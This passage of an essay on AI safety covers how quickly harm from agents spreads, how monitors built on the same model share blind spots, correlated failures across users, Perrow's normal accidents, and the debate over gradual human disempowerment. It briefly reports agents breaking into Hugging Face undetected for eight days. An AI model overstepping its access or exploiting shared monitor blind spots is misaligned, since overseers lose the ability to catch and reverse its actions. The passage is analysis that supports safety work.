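A mistake can often be reversed only if someone notices it quickly. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong payments an hour, and the bank can recall a payment within 24 hours. If someone notices after six minutes, the bank can recall all ten payments. After two days there are 4,800, and half are too old to recall. Harm that spreads grows much faster. If a malicious program doubled in number every hour, one copy would become 16 after four hours and nearly 17 million after a day. OpenAI did not learn for eight days that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Fortunately, the agents did nothing that spread in this way.

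Safeguards are also weaker than they seem if they fail for the same reason. Three monitors that each miss one harmful action in 100 would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. But if one harmful action in 1,000 were of a kind that none of the monitors could detect, they would miss at least one in 1,000. This could easily happen if all three ran on the same AI model.

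Failures can also be connected across users. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one happens each day, and a small support team can deal with it. If a shared flaw makes the agent fail at every company at once, the average is the same, but typically no failures happen for many years and then 10,000 happen on one day. A long record without failures would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They recommend decentralisation partly for this reason.

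In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not prevent these accidents, because the devices make the system even more complex.

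A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture does not stop the rest of its work. An organisation that lets AI agents call on one another, share software and act within seconds becomes more complex and more tightly coupled. Adding delays and keeping systems separate would loosen the coupling but make the agents less useful. Perrow's argument does not mean that complex, tightly coupled systems cannot be made safer. Flying is one such system, and it has become very safe, partly because investigators learn from each crash. This was possible because no single crash destroyed the industry.

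### Many safe delegations and less control overall

So far, the question has been whether one system is safe enough for a particular use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over society as a whole even if AI systems always did what people asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its citizens educated and willing to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues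 fear that governments living on AI profits would be in the same position, with automated police and armies that never refuse an order.

Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't. Attempts to correct the problem can also move it elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on that support at the same time as the state stops needing them.

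This is a serious problem for the reversibility test. One company can reverse its decision to automate by hiring people again, but a whole economy may be unable to do so, because nobody trains for work that they expect machines to take over. Many reversible steps could add up to an irreversible change. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning individual systems would not be enough. One of them, David Duvenaud, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with its user.

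Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If people own the AI systems, they receive the income even when nobody earns a wage. The few dozen people in charge of leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and he thinks a group that small could coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

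This is little comfort to most people, who would lose control whether power went to machines or to a few owners. Legal ownership doesn't guarantee influence either. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But the kings of England noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and executed him, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline.

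Davidson also argues that people could gain effective control by handing decisions to aligned AI, because it would make better decisions than they do. This fits the definition of control as the ability to set and achieve goals, as long as people can still change the goals and take the decisions back. He adds that if a problem develops gradually, people have time to understand it and respond. But responding may require economic and political influence, and people may have lost much of theirs by the time the problem is obvious.

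Another criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the risk worse, so in their scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. Customers can ruin a sound bank, for example, by withdrawing their money because they think it will fail. Fear of AI could therefore lead to political movements and conflict before AI systems have much power. Jedlička thinks these reactions, as well as advanced AI itself, could cause some of the most serious disruption. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, such opposition is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need the protesters.
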